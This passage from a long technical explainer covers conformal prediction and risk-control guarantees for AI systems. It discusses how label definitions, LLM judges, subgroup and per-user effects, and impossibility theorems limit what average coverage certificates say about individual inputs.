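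Rare actions may need very large sets. The theorem allows coverage to exceed its target by up to the number of actions divided by the product of n+1 and the action's probability. With four actions, 999 calibration cases and an action chosen 2% of the time, this is 20 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't rule out sets that include every diagnosis.

In a test on chest X-rays with four diagnoses, four actions and a 5% target, only the method of Zhu and colleagues achieved valid coverage for every action. It also made fewer critical errors than the alternatives and was the only method to recommend quarantine, which it did for 2.7% of the test images. However, its sets contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average. The closest earlier method averaged 3.25, so the stronger guarantee made the sets only slightly larger, but both methods ruled out less than one diagnosis per patient on average.

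### What counts as wrong

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) certifies a router that sends some queries to a cheap model and the rest to GPT-4. The guarantee is selective because it bounds the failure rate among queries sent to the cheap model. The paper counts a failure only when the cheap model is wrong and GPT-4 is right, so a query that both models would get wrong counts as safe.

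On school mathematics problems, 28% of the queries sent to the cheap model failed in this sense, against a target of 30%. The share of those queries answered wrongly could be much higher. If both models made the same mistakes, the certified failure rate would be zero however many mistakes they made. This definition suits a company that wants to know whether the cheap model reduces quality, but a user can't rely on it to decide whether to trust an answer.

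Other definitions leave similar gaps. One convention counts a filtered answer as factual even if it has no claims left. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for certifying that a set of responses contains at least one that is acceptable. A user who reads only one response from the set has no guarantee that it is acceptable.

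What counts as a failure also depends on how the outputs are labelled. Liu and colleagues study models that translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Developers often label a generated query by running it and a reference query on one sample database and comparing the results. Queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance, which hides errors. The reference query can also be wrong. In one case, it searched for a student under the name "timmothy ward" and found nothing, because the database stores the name with capital letters. The model's query returned the student's phone number, which the labelling method would count as an error.

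Liu and colleagues calibrated an abstention rule to a 10% target using labels from the sample database. They then compared the resulting joint risk under three kinds of label: the sample-database labels, labels from a stricter test that required the two queries to agree on dozens of databases, and labels from two SQL specialists who could not see the automatic ones.

| Source of labels | Risk for XiYan-32B | Risk for Kwai-32B |
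|---|---|---|
| One sample database | 9.89% | 9.84% |
| Stricter test on many databases | 12.96% | 20.25% |
| SQL experts | 19.99% | 17.21% |

The certificate was accurate for the labels used to calibrate it, but the experts found nearly twice as many errors. The stricter test wasn't a safe substitute because it gave too low an estimate of the errors experts found for one model and too high an estimate for the other. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the stricter test and only about 37% of those that failed it. These results cover two models and one benchmark of 508 questions, so the size of the gap may differ for other models or benchmarks.

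### When a model does the labelling

Developers often save on expert time by having a second language model judge the outputs. Suppose the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good outputs. If the true failure rate is r, the judge flags a share

q = s·r + f·(1 − r), so r = (q − f)/(s − f).

If the judge flags 5% of outputs, catches half of the failures and never flags a good output, the true failure rate is 10%. False alarms have the opposite effect. If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs, a judged rate of 5% implies a true rate of only 2.3%.

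*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction, which statisticians developed for screening tests, and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and f. Estimating these rates requires outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. In one example, the judge catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. A 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide then requires about 200 human labels, half of them on failures.

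Those human labels could instead measure the failure rate directly. Suppose people label 400 random outputs and find 40 failures, of which the judge caught 20. With 95% confidence, the judge catches at least 36% of failures (s). Suppose it also flags 5% of a very large stream. If we take its false-alarm rate f as 0, the least favourable value, the true failure rate is at most 5/36, or about 14%. The 400 human labels alone give an upper bound of about 13%, so the judge has not improved the bound.

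*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when a judge helps. Its method uses a small human-labelled set to estimate s, the share of failures the judge catches, and f, the share of good outputs it wrongly flags. It converts the target α into a limit on the judged failure rate, f + (s − f)α, lowers that limit to allow for sampling error, and certifies the system if its judged rate is below the lowered limit. When the true failure rate and the target are both near 5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures meets the condition if it wrongly flags 3% of good outputs but not if it wrongly flags 5%.

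Feng and colleagues call their error control finite-sample, but their theorem has an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 human labels contain about one failure, far too few to estimate s.

Experiments suggest that using model judges rarely reduces the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers on two benchmarks. A calibrated judge needed fewer human labels than direct auditing in only 6 of 56 pairs on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. One judge correctly judged 84% of another model's answers but still needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit, because it separated correct from incorrect answers poorly.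 The comparison also favours the judges, since it leaves out the work of finding enough failures to label. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges had an advantage on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models, but one did on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's errors without estimating s and f. It takes the judged failure rate on a large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a small random sample. In the example with 400 labels, people found 20 more failures than the judge, so the correction adds 5 points and the estimate becomes 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size. A certificate also needs an upper bound, and Hoeffding's inequality would add another 12 points with 400 labels.

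*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) emphasises that the human labels must be of good quality and come from a random sample. In its simulated example, a feature made answers plainer and shorter, but the judge favoured long answers, so its scores did not show the benefit. With fifteen human labels for each version, the correction was able to show it.

A developer can also let the judge abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to bound the share of wrong verdicts among the cases the judge decides. This bound has the same weakness as overall accuracy. If 5% of the decided outputs are failures, a judge that approves all of them is wrong only 5% of the time but catches no failures.

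### Harms beyond a single output

Even a perfect judge can label only what is visible when it checks an output. An answer that reassures someone about a symptom may look reasonable and still lead them to see a doctor months too late. The company could follow up with users before assigning labels, but the certificate would then describe the assistant as it was months earlier.

Other harms build up over many outputs. Yu and colleagues handled this for software agents by computing one loss per episode. The company could similarly compute one loss per user over a year of conversations, but it would have far fewer cases. If its 999 prompts came from 50 users, it would have only 50 cases, too few to certify a 5% target at 95% confidence even if none were failures.

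Some harms arise only from the combined effect on many users. A navigation assistant might send thousands of drivers down the same side street. Each recommendation would be good by itself, but together they would block the road. The loss from one answer then depends on what the assistant told everyone else, so experts who label the answers one at a time will miss the harm. The company can't solve this by computing one loss for the whole city, because that would give it only a single case.

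## How can an average guarantee leave some groups and users at high risk?

In the running example, suppose users see a wrong answer on 3% of general prompts, 10% of coding prompts and 60% of dose prompts. Weighted by each group's share of the traffic, the risk is

0.90 × 3% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 60% = 4.7%.

Most people who ask about a dose get a wrong answer, even though the 5% certificate is true. The selective risk, which is the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, is even higher for dose questions. It is 80% if the assistant answers three-quarters of them.

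At these rates, the 999 calibration prompts contain about 27 wrong answers to general questions, 8 to coding questions and 12 to dose questions. Conformal risk control uses only the total, and 47 is within the 49 it allows. Sorting the labels by topic would show that 12 of the 20 dose questions got wrong answers, which puts the failure rate for doses between 36% and 81% at 95% confidence.

An average guarantee can leave one group at high risk when the doubt score works poorly for that group. If the model is confident when it gives wrong doses, those answers pass the same cutoff as its correct general answers. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020) describe the same pattern in prediction sets, where methods with only a marginal guarantee tend to work well on easy examples and poorly on difficult ones.

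### The largest risk a group can have

Let π be a group's share of prompts, r its risk and s the risk on all other prompts. If the certificate is true, then

πr + (1 − π)s ≤ α.

Since s can't be negative, πr ≤ α, so r ≤ α/π. A group reaches this limit if the other prompts never fail.

With a 5% target, a group that makes up half of all prompts can have a risk of up to 10%, and one that makes up a fifth can have up to 25%. The limit for coding questions is 62.5%. When π is at most α, the limit is 100% or more, so the certificate gives no information about the risk for dose questions or any other group that makes up 5% of prompts or less. Knowing the risk on other prompts helps only if that risk is close to the target. For dose questions, that risk would have to exceed 3.1% to bring the limit below 100%.

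The company could try to protect dose questions by tightening the overall target. To show that the risk on dose questions is at most 5%, it would need an overall target of 0.1%, which takes at least 2,995 prompts without a failure. Testing dose questions directly would support the same claim at 95% confidence with 59 labelled questions and no failures, and would still allow the assistant to make ordinary mistakes on other topics.

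### Measured gaps in medicine

Medical researchers have measured such gaps in groups that matter to patients. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict who had ever had a heart attack. For each person, their conformal method returned "yes", "no", both answers or neither. The target was 90% coverage, and the method met it overall. Coverage by group depended on how they set the threshold:

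| Group | One threshold for everyone | Separate thresholds by sex | Separate thresholds by sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Men | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| Ages 18–39 | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Ages 40–59 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Ages 60 and over | 82% | 82% | 90% |

With one threshold for everyone, the people at highest risk of heart disease had the lowest coverage. The pattern was almost identical for three kinds of model. Separate thresholds for men and women closed the coverage gap between the sexes but didn't improve coverage for older people, so a guarantee for one set of groups doesn't carry over to another.

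Calibrating by sex and age brought coverage in every group to about 90%, but among people aged 60 and over, the share who received both answers, which would send them to a clinician, rose from 59% to 71%. In the youngest group, coverage fell from 99% to 90%, and 9.5% of people received an empty set. The model was already right about nearly everyone under 40, so calibration could lower coverage to 90% only by withholding correct answers. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got better results by keeping the common threshold for the youngest group and using separate ones for everyone else.

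Better coverage did not make the single answers reliable, because coverage counts an answer of "both" as a success. Under the common threshold, 44% of the single answers for people aged 60 and over were wrong. After the repair, the method gave only 29% of this group a single answer and still missed the truth for 9.9% of the group, so about a third of the single answers were wrong.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), Zhong, Wang and colleagues studied Alzheimer's forecasts that predicted patients' biomarkers and cognitive scores up to four years ahead in two cohorts of 400 and 658 people. For each of nine attributes, such as age, education and genetic risk, they chose one subgroup, usually the one at highest risk, before looking at coverage. They then checked coverage for 68 combinations of subgroup, cohort, forecasting model and target.

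A band calibrated on the whole population fell more than one percentage point short of its target in 44% of these 68 combinations. Calibrating on each subgroup alone did worse, falling short in 71%. At least one of the two methods fell short in 57 of the combinations.

Under the population band, coverage for subgroups defined by genetic risk or disease severity was 6.1 points below target on average. Coverage for demographic subgroups was on target on average, but it was about 5 points short for people aged 80 and over and up to 9 points short for people with less education. Coverage was lowest where risks combined. Patients who had more severe symptoms and carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, had 64% coverage against a 90% target. Some of these subgroups had only a few dozen test visits, so the individual figures are rough.

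Zhong and colleagues trace the shortfalls to two causes. The population band is too narrow for patients whose outcomes are unusually hard to predict, and calibrating it on more people from the same population doesn't widen it. A band calibrated on one subgroup can fail because there are too few patients. By the rank argument, a band that extends to the largest error among five patients covers the next one with a probability of only 83%. For patients with two copies of APOE4, separate calibration lowered coverage from 87% to 56%, against a 90% target. (The standard rule would have returned an unlimited band for such a small group.)

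Users may also be unable to tell in advance who belongs to a group with below-target coverage. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to recognise seven skin conditions and calibrated them on 500 images at a time. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma and the other five conditions. A doctor can't look up whether a patient belongs to the melanoma group, because the system is supposed to determine that.

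Mehrtens and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would satisfy a 90% guarantee. Even zero coverage for black patients would satisfy it, by the α/π bound, if coverage for white patients were about 95%.

### From prompts to people

Each person counted once in the heart study, but the company's certificate gives each prompt equal weight, so someone who sends 81 prompts a month counts 81 times as much as someone who sends one.

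Suppose the assistant has 1,000 users. A hundred of them send 81 prompts each and have learned to phrase their questions well, so only 2% of their prompts fail. The other 900 send one prompt each, and 30% of those fail. The 100 heavy users account for 90% of the prompts, so the failure rate per prompt is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If every user counts equally, the average failure rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%.

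In general, the per-prompt rate minus the per-user rate equals the covariance between a user's number of prompts and failure rate, divided by the average number of prompts per user. The two rates are equal if heavy and light users have the same failure rate. The per-prompt rate is lower if heavy users have lower failure rates, as in the example, and higher if theirs are higher.

Users also send more than one prompt, and they may care whether the assistant will ever mislead them. Suppose everyone sends 20 prompts and 5% of all prompts fail, an average of one failure per user. If the failures are concentrated on as few users as possible, 5% of users see 20 failures each and the rest see none. If failures are independent and equally likely for everyone, about 64% of users (1 − 0.95²⁰) see at least one. If failures are spread evenly, every user sees exactly one.

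| Prompts per user | All failures on the same users | Independent failures | Failures spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% | 100% |

The table shows the share of users who see at least one failure under each pattern. Every pattern is compatible with a per-prompt failure rate of 5%, but they call for different responses. If failures are concentrated among a few users, the assistant never works for those people, perhaps because they write in a language it handles badly. If failures are spread across all users, everyone who uses the assistant for long enough will see a wrong answer.

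The company can get a per-user guarantee from a per-prompt one by assuming that every failure hits a different user. If each user sends 20 prompts, the share of users who see a failure is at most 20 times the per-prompt rate. Keeping that share below 5% requires a per-prompt target of 0.25%, which takes at least 1,197 clean prompts. The company could instead label the complete histories of 59 random users, or 1,180 prompts, and also learn how failures cluster. If 2% of users see nothing but failures, the per-prompt rate is 2%, and multiplying by 20 gives a useless limit of 40%, whereas a large enough sample of users could show that the true share is below 5%.

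### What to sample for a claim about users

A claim about users requires a random sample of users. Drawing prompts from the traffic log selects heavy users more often, and drawing many prompts from a few users produces clusters of similar prompts that a new user's prompt may not fit. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, explain this problem using repeated measurements on patients. Each patient has their own distribution of results, so measurements from one patient resemble each other. A new patient's measurement is not exchangeable with a pool that contains several from each earlier patient, because someone shown all the measurements could look for the one that doesn't belong to a cluster.

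Dunn and colleagues' simplest solution is to draw one measurement at random from each patient and discard the rest. The remaining measurements are independent draws from one source, so the usual rank argument applies. A useful two-sided interval with coverage 1 − α then requires at least 2/α − 1 patients, or 39 for 95% coverage. They also repeat the random draw many times and combine the results, which uses more of the data and makes the result depend less on which measurements are drawn. This lowers the proven coverage guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, although coverage in practice stays close to 1 − α.

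*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) keeps all the data and reweights it. With K calibration users, each user gets a total weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among that user's prompts. The remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinitely large score that stands in for the new user. The threshold is the smallest score with at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it. Coverage for a prompt from a new user is then at least 1 − α and, if scores from different users never tie, at most 1 − α + 2/(K+1). With 1,000 prompts from 50 users, coverage can exceed the target by up to 3.9 percentage points. For 1,000 independent prompts, ordinary split conformal prediction exceeds it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

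The same idea works with conformal risk control. The company computes each user's average loss at a given cutoff and treats that average as a single case. With 50 users and a 5% target, a cutoff passes only if the 50 user averages have a mean of at most 3.1%. With fewer than 19 users, no cutoff passes, however many prompts each user sent.

A distribution-free guarantee has to hold in the worst case, where each user's prompts all succeed or all fail together. More prompts from the same user then add no information, so the effective sample size is the number of users. Suppose the company labels 20 prompts from each of 50 users and finds no failures. If all 1,000 prompts were independent, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.3%. In the worst case, it has only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound is 5.8%.

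Real data usually lie between these extremes. If each user contributes m prompts and the losses on any two of them have correlation ρ, statisticians divide the total number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get an effective sample size. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, 1,000 prompts estimate the average loss about as precisely as 208 independent ones. A certificate that uses this figure relies on an estimate of ρ, so it is no longer distribution-free.

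The method of Lee, Barber and Willett assumes that the observations within a group are exchangeable. Turns in a conversation violate this assumption because later questions respond to earlier answers, and a mistake in the second turn can carry through to the tenth. The company can instead sample whole conversations and give each one a single loss, as Yu and colleagues did with agent episodes, so that only the conversations need to be exchangeable. If one user can have several conversations in the sample, the company has to draw users first.

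Replayed conversations have the same limit as replayed agent episodes. If the assistant abstains in the third turn, the user may rephrase the question or leave, so the company needs to record new conversations with the chosen cutoff in place.

All these guarantees apply to a new user drawn at random. For an existing user, Dunn and colleagues' approach can calibrate on that user's data alone, but a 95% target then requires at least 19 labelled observations from that user. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers cases where a few observations from a new group are already available. Its guarantee still averages over groups, so it doesn't apply to each user individually.

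### Finding the groups that fail

If the company knows which groups matter, it can label enough prompts from each and count the failures. Otherwise, it has to search for high-risk groups, which produces false alarms. Suppose it sorts 1,000 prompts into 50 groups of 20, and every group has a true failure rate of 5%. The chance that at least one group has an observed failure rate of 20% or more is about 55%.

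*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) turns the search for uneven risk into a prediction problem. If every input has the same chance of failure, no classifier can predict failures better than a constant guess. A classifier that does so on new data is therefore evidence that the risk varies across inputs.

In the running example, the company would split its labelled test prompts into five parts. It would train a classifier on four parts to predict failures, apply it to the fifth, and rotate until every prompt had a prediction. For each prompt, the classifier in effect guesses whether the failure rate for similar prompts is above or below α. The prompt's score is its loss minus α if the guess is "above", and α minus its loss if the guess is "below". With perfect guesses, the average score equals the average distance between α and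 the failure rate for each kind of prompt. Worse guesses can only lower the expected score, so the average score is a lower bound on that distance, apart from sampling error.

Braun and colleagues tested this on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the spread of the outcomes. They built one collection of prediction sets with uneven coverage and another with exactly 90% coverage for every input. On 1,500 test cases, their method estimated an average deviation of 9.1 points for the uneven sets (the true value was 9.8) and about zero for the even ones.

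Two common alternatives failed to distinguish the uneven sets from the even ones. One clusters the inputs and averages the coverage gaps across clusters. The average gap was 1.6 points for the uneven sets and 1.4 for the even ones. The other, which Cauchois and colleagues introduced, searches for the slice of the input space with the lowest coverage. That coverage was 74% for the uneven sets and 79% for the even ones. The low figure for the even sets is a false alarm of the kind that searching for the worst slice produces.

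The diagnostic's result depends on which classifier it uses. On eight real datasets, clustering detected less than half as much deviation as the best classifiers did. A result near zero may therefore mean that coverage is even or that the classifier missed the pattern. These experiments used tables of numbers and categories. Braun and colleagues recommend a strong text classifier for text, but they did not test one.

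The headline figure is also an average, so it can hide a high failure rate in a small group. In the running example, the groups have failure rates of 3%, 10% and 60% against a target of 5%, but the average deviation is only 3.3 points, of which dose questions contribute 1.1. The company learns more by finding the prompts with the highest predicted failure rates and then labelling new prompts of the same kind. It needs new prompts because the original ones were selected for their high predictions, which could bias the estimated failure rate.

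### Is an average guarantee useful?

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a series of blog posts that guarantees like these are often of little value. *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, by Jessica Hullman, summarises his case. Recht argues that decision makers want a guarantee for the case in front of them, not an average over cases, and that acting on predictions can change the data and break exchangeability. He also says researchers focus on whether a guarantee holds and neglect whether the prediction sets are small enough to use. If people can correct a bad decision later, he adds, starting with a single best guess is nearly as good as using a prediction set.

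John Cherian, in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, responds to another of Recht's complaints, that the guarantee also averages over calibration sets. Cherian suggests reading the guarantee as a correction for bias. If the threshold is simply set so that a share α of the calibration scores lies above it, coverage is slightly too low on average, and conformal prediction removes the shortfall. In the running example, the correction is about 0.1 percentage points, while random variation in the calibration set moves the risk by about 0.7 points.

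This concedes a good deal to Recht, because the adjustment that makes the finite-sample guarantee exact is much smaller than the sampling error. Cherian instead sees the practical value in testing on data the model has not seen and in choosing a good score. He leaves the question about individual cases to a later post, so his reply doesn't defend the 5% figure as information about an individual dose question.

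Hullman accepts Recht's list of limitations but not his conclusion. She argues that no method captures all the uncertainty in a prediction, so the value of a prediction set depends on the decision and on what people would use instead. A hurried doctor who sees several possible diagnoses may consider one they would have overlooked. The extra options could also distract them, so Hullman calls for experiments. Her *conformal prediction and people* (2024) discusses how people use prediction sets compared with the alternatives.

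One research team responded to Hullman's first post with the results of a preregistered randomised trial. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage. Since both kinds of set had the same average guarantee, the benefit must have come from varying the set size with the difficulty of the case. The trial supports Hullman's view that prediction sets can help people, but it doesn't show that the guarantee itself helped.

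Recht's argument about corrections also depends on whether the user can correct the error in time. A programmer will usually discover faulty code from the assistant when it doesn't run, but someone who takes the wrong dose may have no chance to correct it. The average is most useful to whoever bears the total cost of failures, such as an insurer or the company itself. A commenter who works with insurance claims similarly argued under a later post of Hullman's that a threshold can work well across a population without showing whether an invasive test is worthwhile for one patient.

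That post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists mistakes that Hullman found in medical papers. One is to treat the guarantee as if it applied to each patient. She cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presented conformal prediction as a source of personalised measures of uncertainty. The mistake is easy to make because the method uses information about the patient and the prediction set differs from one patient to the next, but the 90% refers to the population. In the heart study, a 70-year-old who read the 90% as a personal figure would have been relying on a method with 82% coverage for people of that age.

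Conformal methods can offer guarantees for groups chosen in advance as well as averages, as the thresholds by sex and age showed. Mehrtens and colleagues acknowledge this but object that each combination of attributes needs its own calibration data, and that a hospital with that much data on a rare condition might do better to train the model on it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies how far a guarantee can go towards individual cases, and a useful one for every possible input is not possible without further assumptions.

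## Why can no method guarantee the risk for every individual input?

Exact conditional coverage is a guarantee for each input separately. Write X for the input, Y for its correct answer, and C(x) for the set of answers that a method returns for input x. A method has exact conditional coverage at level 1 − α if

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and almost every input x. The probability still averages over the draw of the calibration set, and over the correct answer where that varies between cases with the same input. It no longer averages over inputs. "Almost every" allows exceptions only on a set of inputs with total probability zero.

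Barber and colleagues describe a doctor who tells a patient, "you can expect your blood pressure to go down by 10–15mmHg". Under exact conditional coverage, that range would have a 95% chance of being right for people with exactly this patient's age, history and symptoms.

### The impossibility theorem

No useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual input when inputs never repeat. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved this for methods that predict a number. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, a method with exact conditional coverage must return sets of infinite expected length at almost every input that is not an atom. An atom is an input with a positive probability of its own, so it recurs in a large enough sample. Vovk proved the slightly stronger result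 that the length is infinite with probability at least 1 − α, so at 95% coverage a patient would get an infinitely long predicted range at least 19 times out of 20.

The theorem holds for every sample size and, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, for every distribution without atoms. A method that is valid for every distribution gives useless ranges on well-behaved data as well as on erratic data.

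Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Pick an input x that is not an atom, and any answer y, however absurd.
2. Imagine a second population that is almost the same as the real one. With a tiny probability ε, a case drawn from it is the planted pair (x, y). Otherwise the case comes from the real population.
3. In the second population, x has positive probability and its correct answer is always y. A method with exact conditional coverage must therefore include y in its set for x with probability at least 1 − α when it uses calibration data from that population.
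4. The probability that n calibration cases include the planted pair is at most nε. Without the pair, the data look just like data from the real population.
5. On real data, the method must therefore include y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability is at least 1 − α.

With 999 calibration cases and ε equal to one in a billion, the planted pair appears in fewer than one calibration set in a million, but the method must still allow for it.

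Because y could be any number, every number belongs to the set with probability at least 95%. On average, the set then contains at least 95% of any stretch of the number line. The stretch can be any length, so the set's expected length is infinite.

One method achieves exactly 95% coverage at every input, but it ignores the data. It returns the set of all possible answers with probability 95% and the empty set with probability 5%. At any input whose individual probability is zero, every other method with this coverage is at least as uninformative.

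Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the same result from classical statistics. They treat a prediction set as the list of answers a hypothesis test does not reject. The test may reject a correct answer at most 5% of the time. It can reject a wrong answer more often only if the data look different when the answer is wrong. They change the distribution only at the input x, where no calibration case falls, so the data look the same whether the answer is correct or wrong.

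### What a marginal guarantee implies for single inputs

A marginal guarantee does limit how many inputs can have low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives the limit from Markov's inequality. If average miscoverage is at most 5%, then at most a fifth of inputs (weighted by how often they occur) can have miscoverage of 25% or more, and at most a tenth can have 50% or more. As many as one input in twenty can have no coverage at all. This is the α/π bound for groups, applied to the inputs with the worst coverage, and it doesn't identify those inputs.

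Colombo also gives a bound that uses the variance of coverage across inputs. Estimates of this variance on four datasets were around 0.01. If the true variance were 0.01, at least 90% of inputs would have coverage of 65% or more, whereas Markov's inequality guarantees only 50% coverage for the same share of inputs. However, the bound requires a known limit on the estimation error at every input, which can't be derived from the data alone.

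### Protecting every group above a minimum size

A patient might accept a weaker guarantee, that coverage is at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share π of the population. Barber and colleagues call this approximate conditional coverage. A group can be any set of inputs, including one that nobody has thought of. With π = 1, this is the marginal guarantee. If it holds for every π above zero, it amounts to exact conditional coverage.

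A stricter marginal guarantee is enough to provide this guarantee. If overall miscoverage is at most απ, miscoverage in each group with a share of at least π is at most απ/π, which is α. An overall target of 0.1% therefore limits miscoverage to 5% for dose questions and for every other group that makes up 2% of inputs.

The 0.1% target requires more calibration data and larger prediction sets. Split conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration cases to meet it without returning the set of all answers, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest calibration score. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a 99.9% interval is 1.7 times as wide as a 95% interval. If they follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it is four times as wide.

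The main theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that no method does essentially better. Let L(a) be the smallest average length of any prediction sets with overall miscoverage of at most a, even if their designer knows the distribution exactly. If no input is an atom, a method with approximate conditional coverage must have an average length of at least the minimum, over all c from 0 to 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(cαπ).

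For each value of c, a simple method builds sets with overall miscoverage cαπ, returns them with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and otherwise returns the empty set. By the argument above, the sets cover at least 1 − cα of every large enough group, so multiplying by the probability of returning them gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Setting c = 1 gives the stricter marginal guarantee, and c = 0 gives the method that ignores the data. By the theorem, no method that meets the guarantee can produce smaller sets on average than the best of these simple methods, run with knowledge of the distribution. For normal errors, 2% groups and a 5% miscoverage target, the best choice is c = 1, and any method that meets the guarantee needs intervals at least 1.7 times as wide, on average, as the best 95% intervals.

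The main step of the proof extends the guarantee from groups of inputs to groups defined by inputs and answers together, such as the 2% of patients with the most extreme changes in blood pressure. Suppose the population were a list of a trillion patients, no two with the same details. Each patient's details would then identify their outcome, so the patients with extreme outcomes would be a group of inputs, and the method would have to cover 95% of them. A sample of 999 from such a long list almost never contains the same patient twice, so it is nearly indistinguishable from a sample of the real population. The method must therefore cover the extreme outcomes in the real population too, which requires wide sets.

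### Ways around the theorems

If the same input occurs many times, a method can calibrate on those cases alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a separate threshold for each repeated input gives exact conditional coverage. As with calibration on a single user's data, a 5% target requires at least 19 cases of that input.

Many datasets fall between repeating inputs constantly and never repeating them. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied such datasets for the related problem of estimating the average answer at each input. They found that confidence intervals can shrink towards zero width only if the effective number of distinct inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size. For 999 cases, that square is about a million, and a sample drawn from more inputs than that will usually contain few or no repeats.

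The company can also protect only a limited family of groups, for example by calibrating separately for a few topics. Barber and colleagues measure the variety of such a family by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Groups of the form "everyone below a certain age" have a VC dimension of 1, because such a group can include or leave out any one person but can't include the older of two people without the younger. The VC dimension is 2 for age ranges with a lower and an upper limit, and d + 1 for groups on one side of a flat boundary in a space with d dimensions.

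If a family of groups can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, the lower bound for all groups still applies, provided the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data, as conformal guarantees do. If the family's VC dimension is small compared with πn/log²n, a variant of split conformal prediction gives the guarantee for every group in the family, with sets close to the best of their form. With 999 cases and 2% groups (π = 0.02), πn/log²n is only 0.4, so the result is mainly useful for much larger samples.

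Assuming a model of the data can give a guarantee at every input, but only if the model is right. Tibshirani and colleagues show that in linear regression with normal errors of constant variance, the textbook prediction interval has exact coverage at every input. The planted pair from the proof can't occur in this model, because a single line determines the average answer at every input, and we can estimate that line from cases elsewhere.

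A weaker assumption is that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers, so a method can learn about an input x from cases near it. Under conditions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman's method has coverage that approaches the target at every input as the sample grows. It also has a marginal guarantee at every sample size. This limiting result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns a fixed sample size. For any sample size n, some distribution changes so sharply near x that n cases are unlikely to reveal the change.

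Convergence can be very slow when inputs have many dimensions. For one local method, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives an error of order (log n/n)^(s/(2s+d)), where s measures smoothness and d is the number of input dimensions. If s = 1 and we ignore the logarithm, halving the error takes 8 times as much data in one dimension and 4,096 times as much in ten. The paper keeps marginal calibration as its main approach, partly because it also works for high-dimensional and unstructured inputs.

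More calibration data also removes only part of the error. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides the coverage error at an input into three parts: error from estimating the score, error from the limited calibration sample, and the mismatch between the cutoff in use and the right one for that input. Confident wrong answers about doses cause the third kind of error, and labelling more prompts from the same traffic won't reduce it. The company needs a better doubt score or a cutoff that varies with the prompt.

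### What carries over to language models

When a prompt comes with a fixed list of answers, the prediction set can't be infinitely long, but a similar limit applies. Vovk proved that the set must include each answer with probability at least 1 − α, at almost every input that is not an atom (a single input with positive probability). For a multiple-choice question with four options and a 95% target, the set must therefore contain at least 3.8 options on average.

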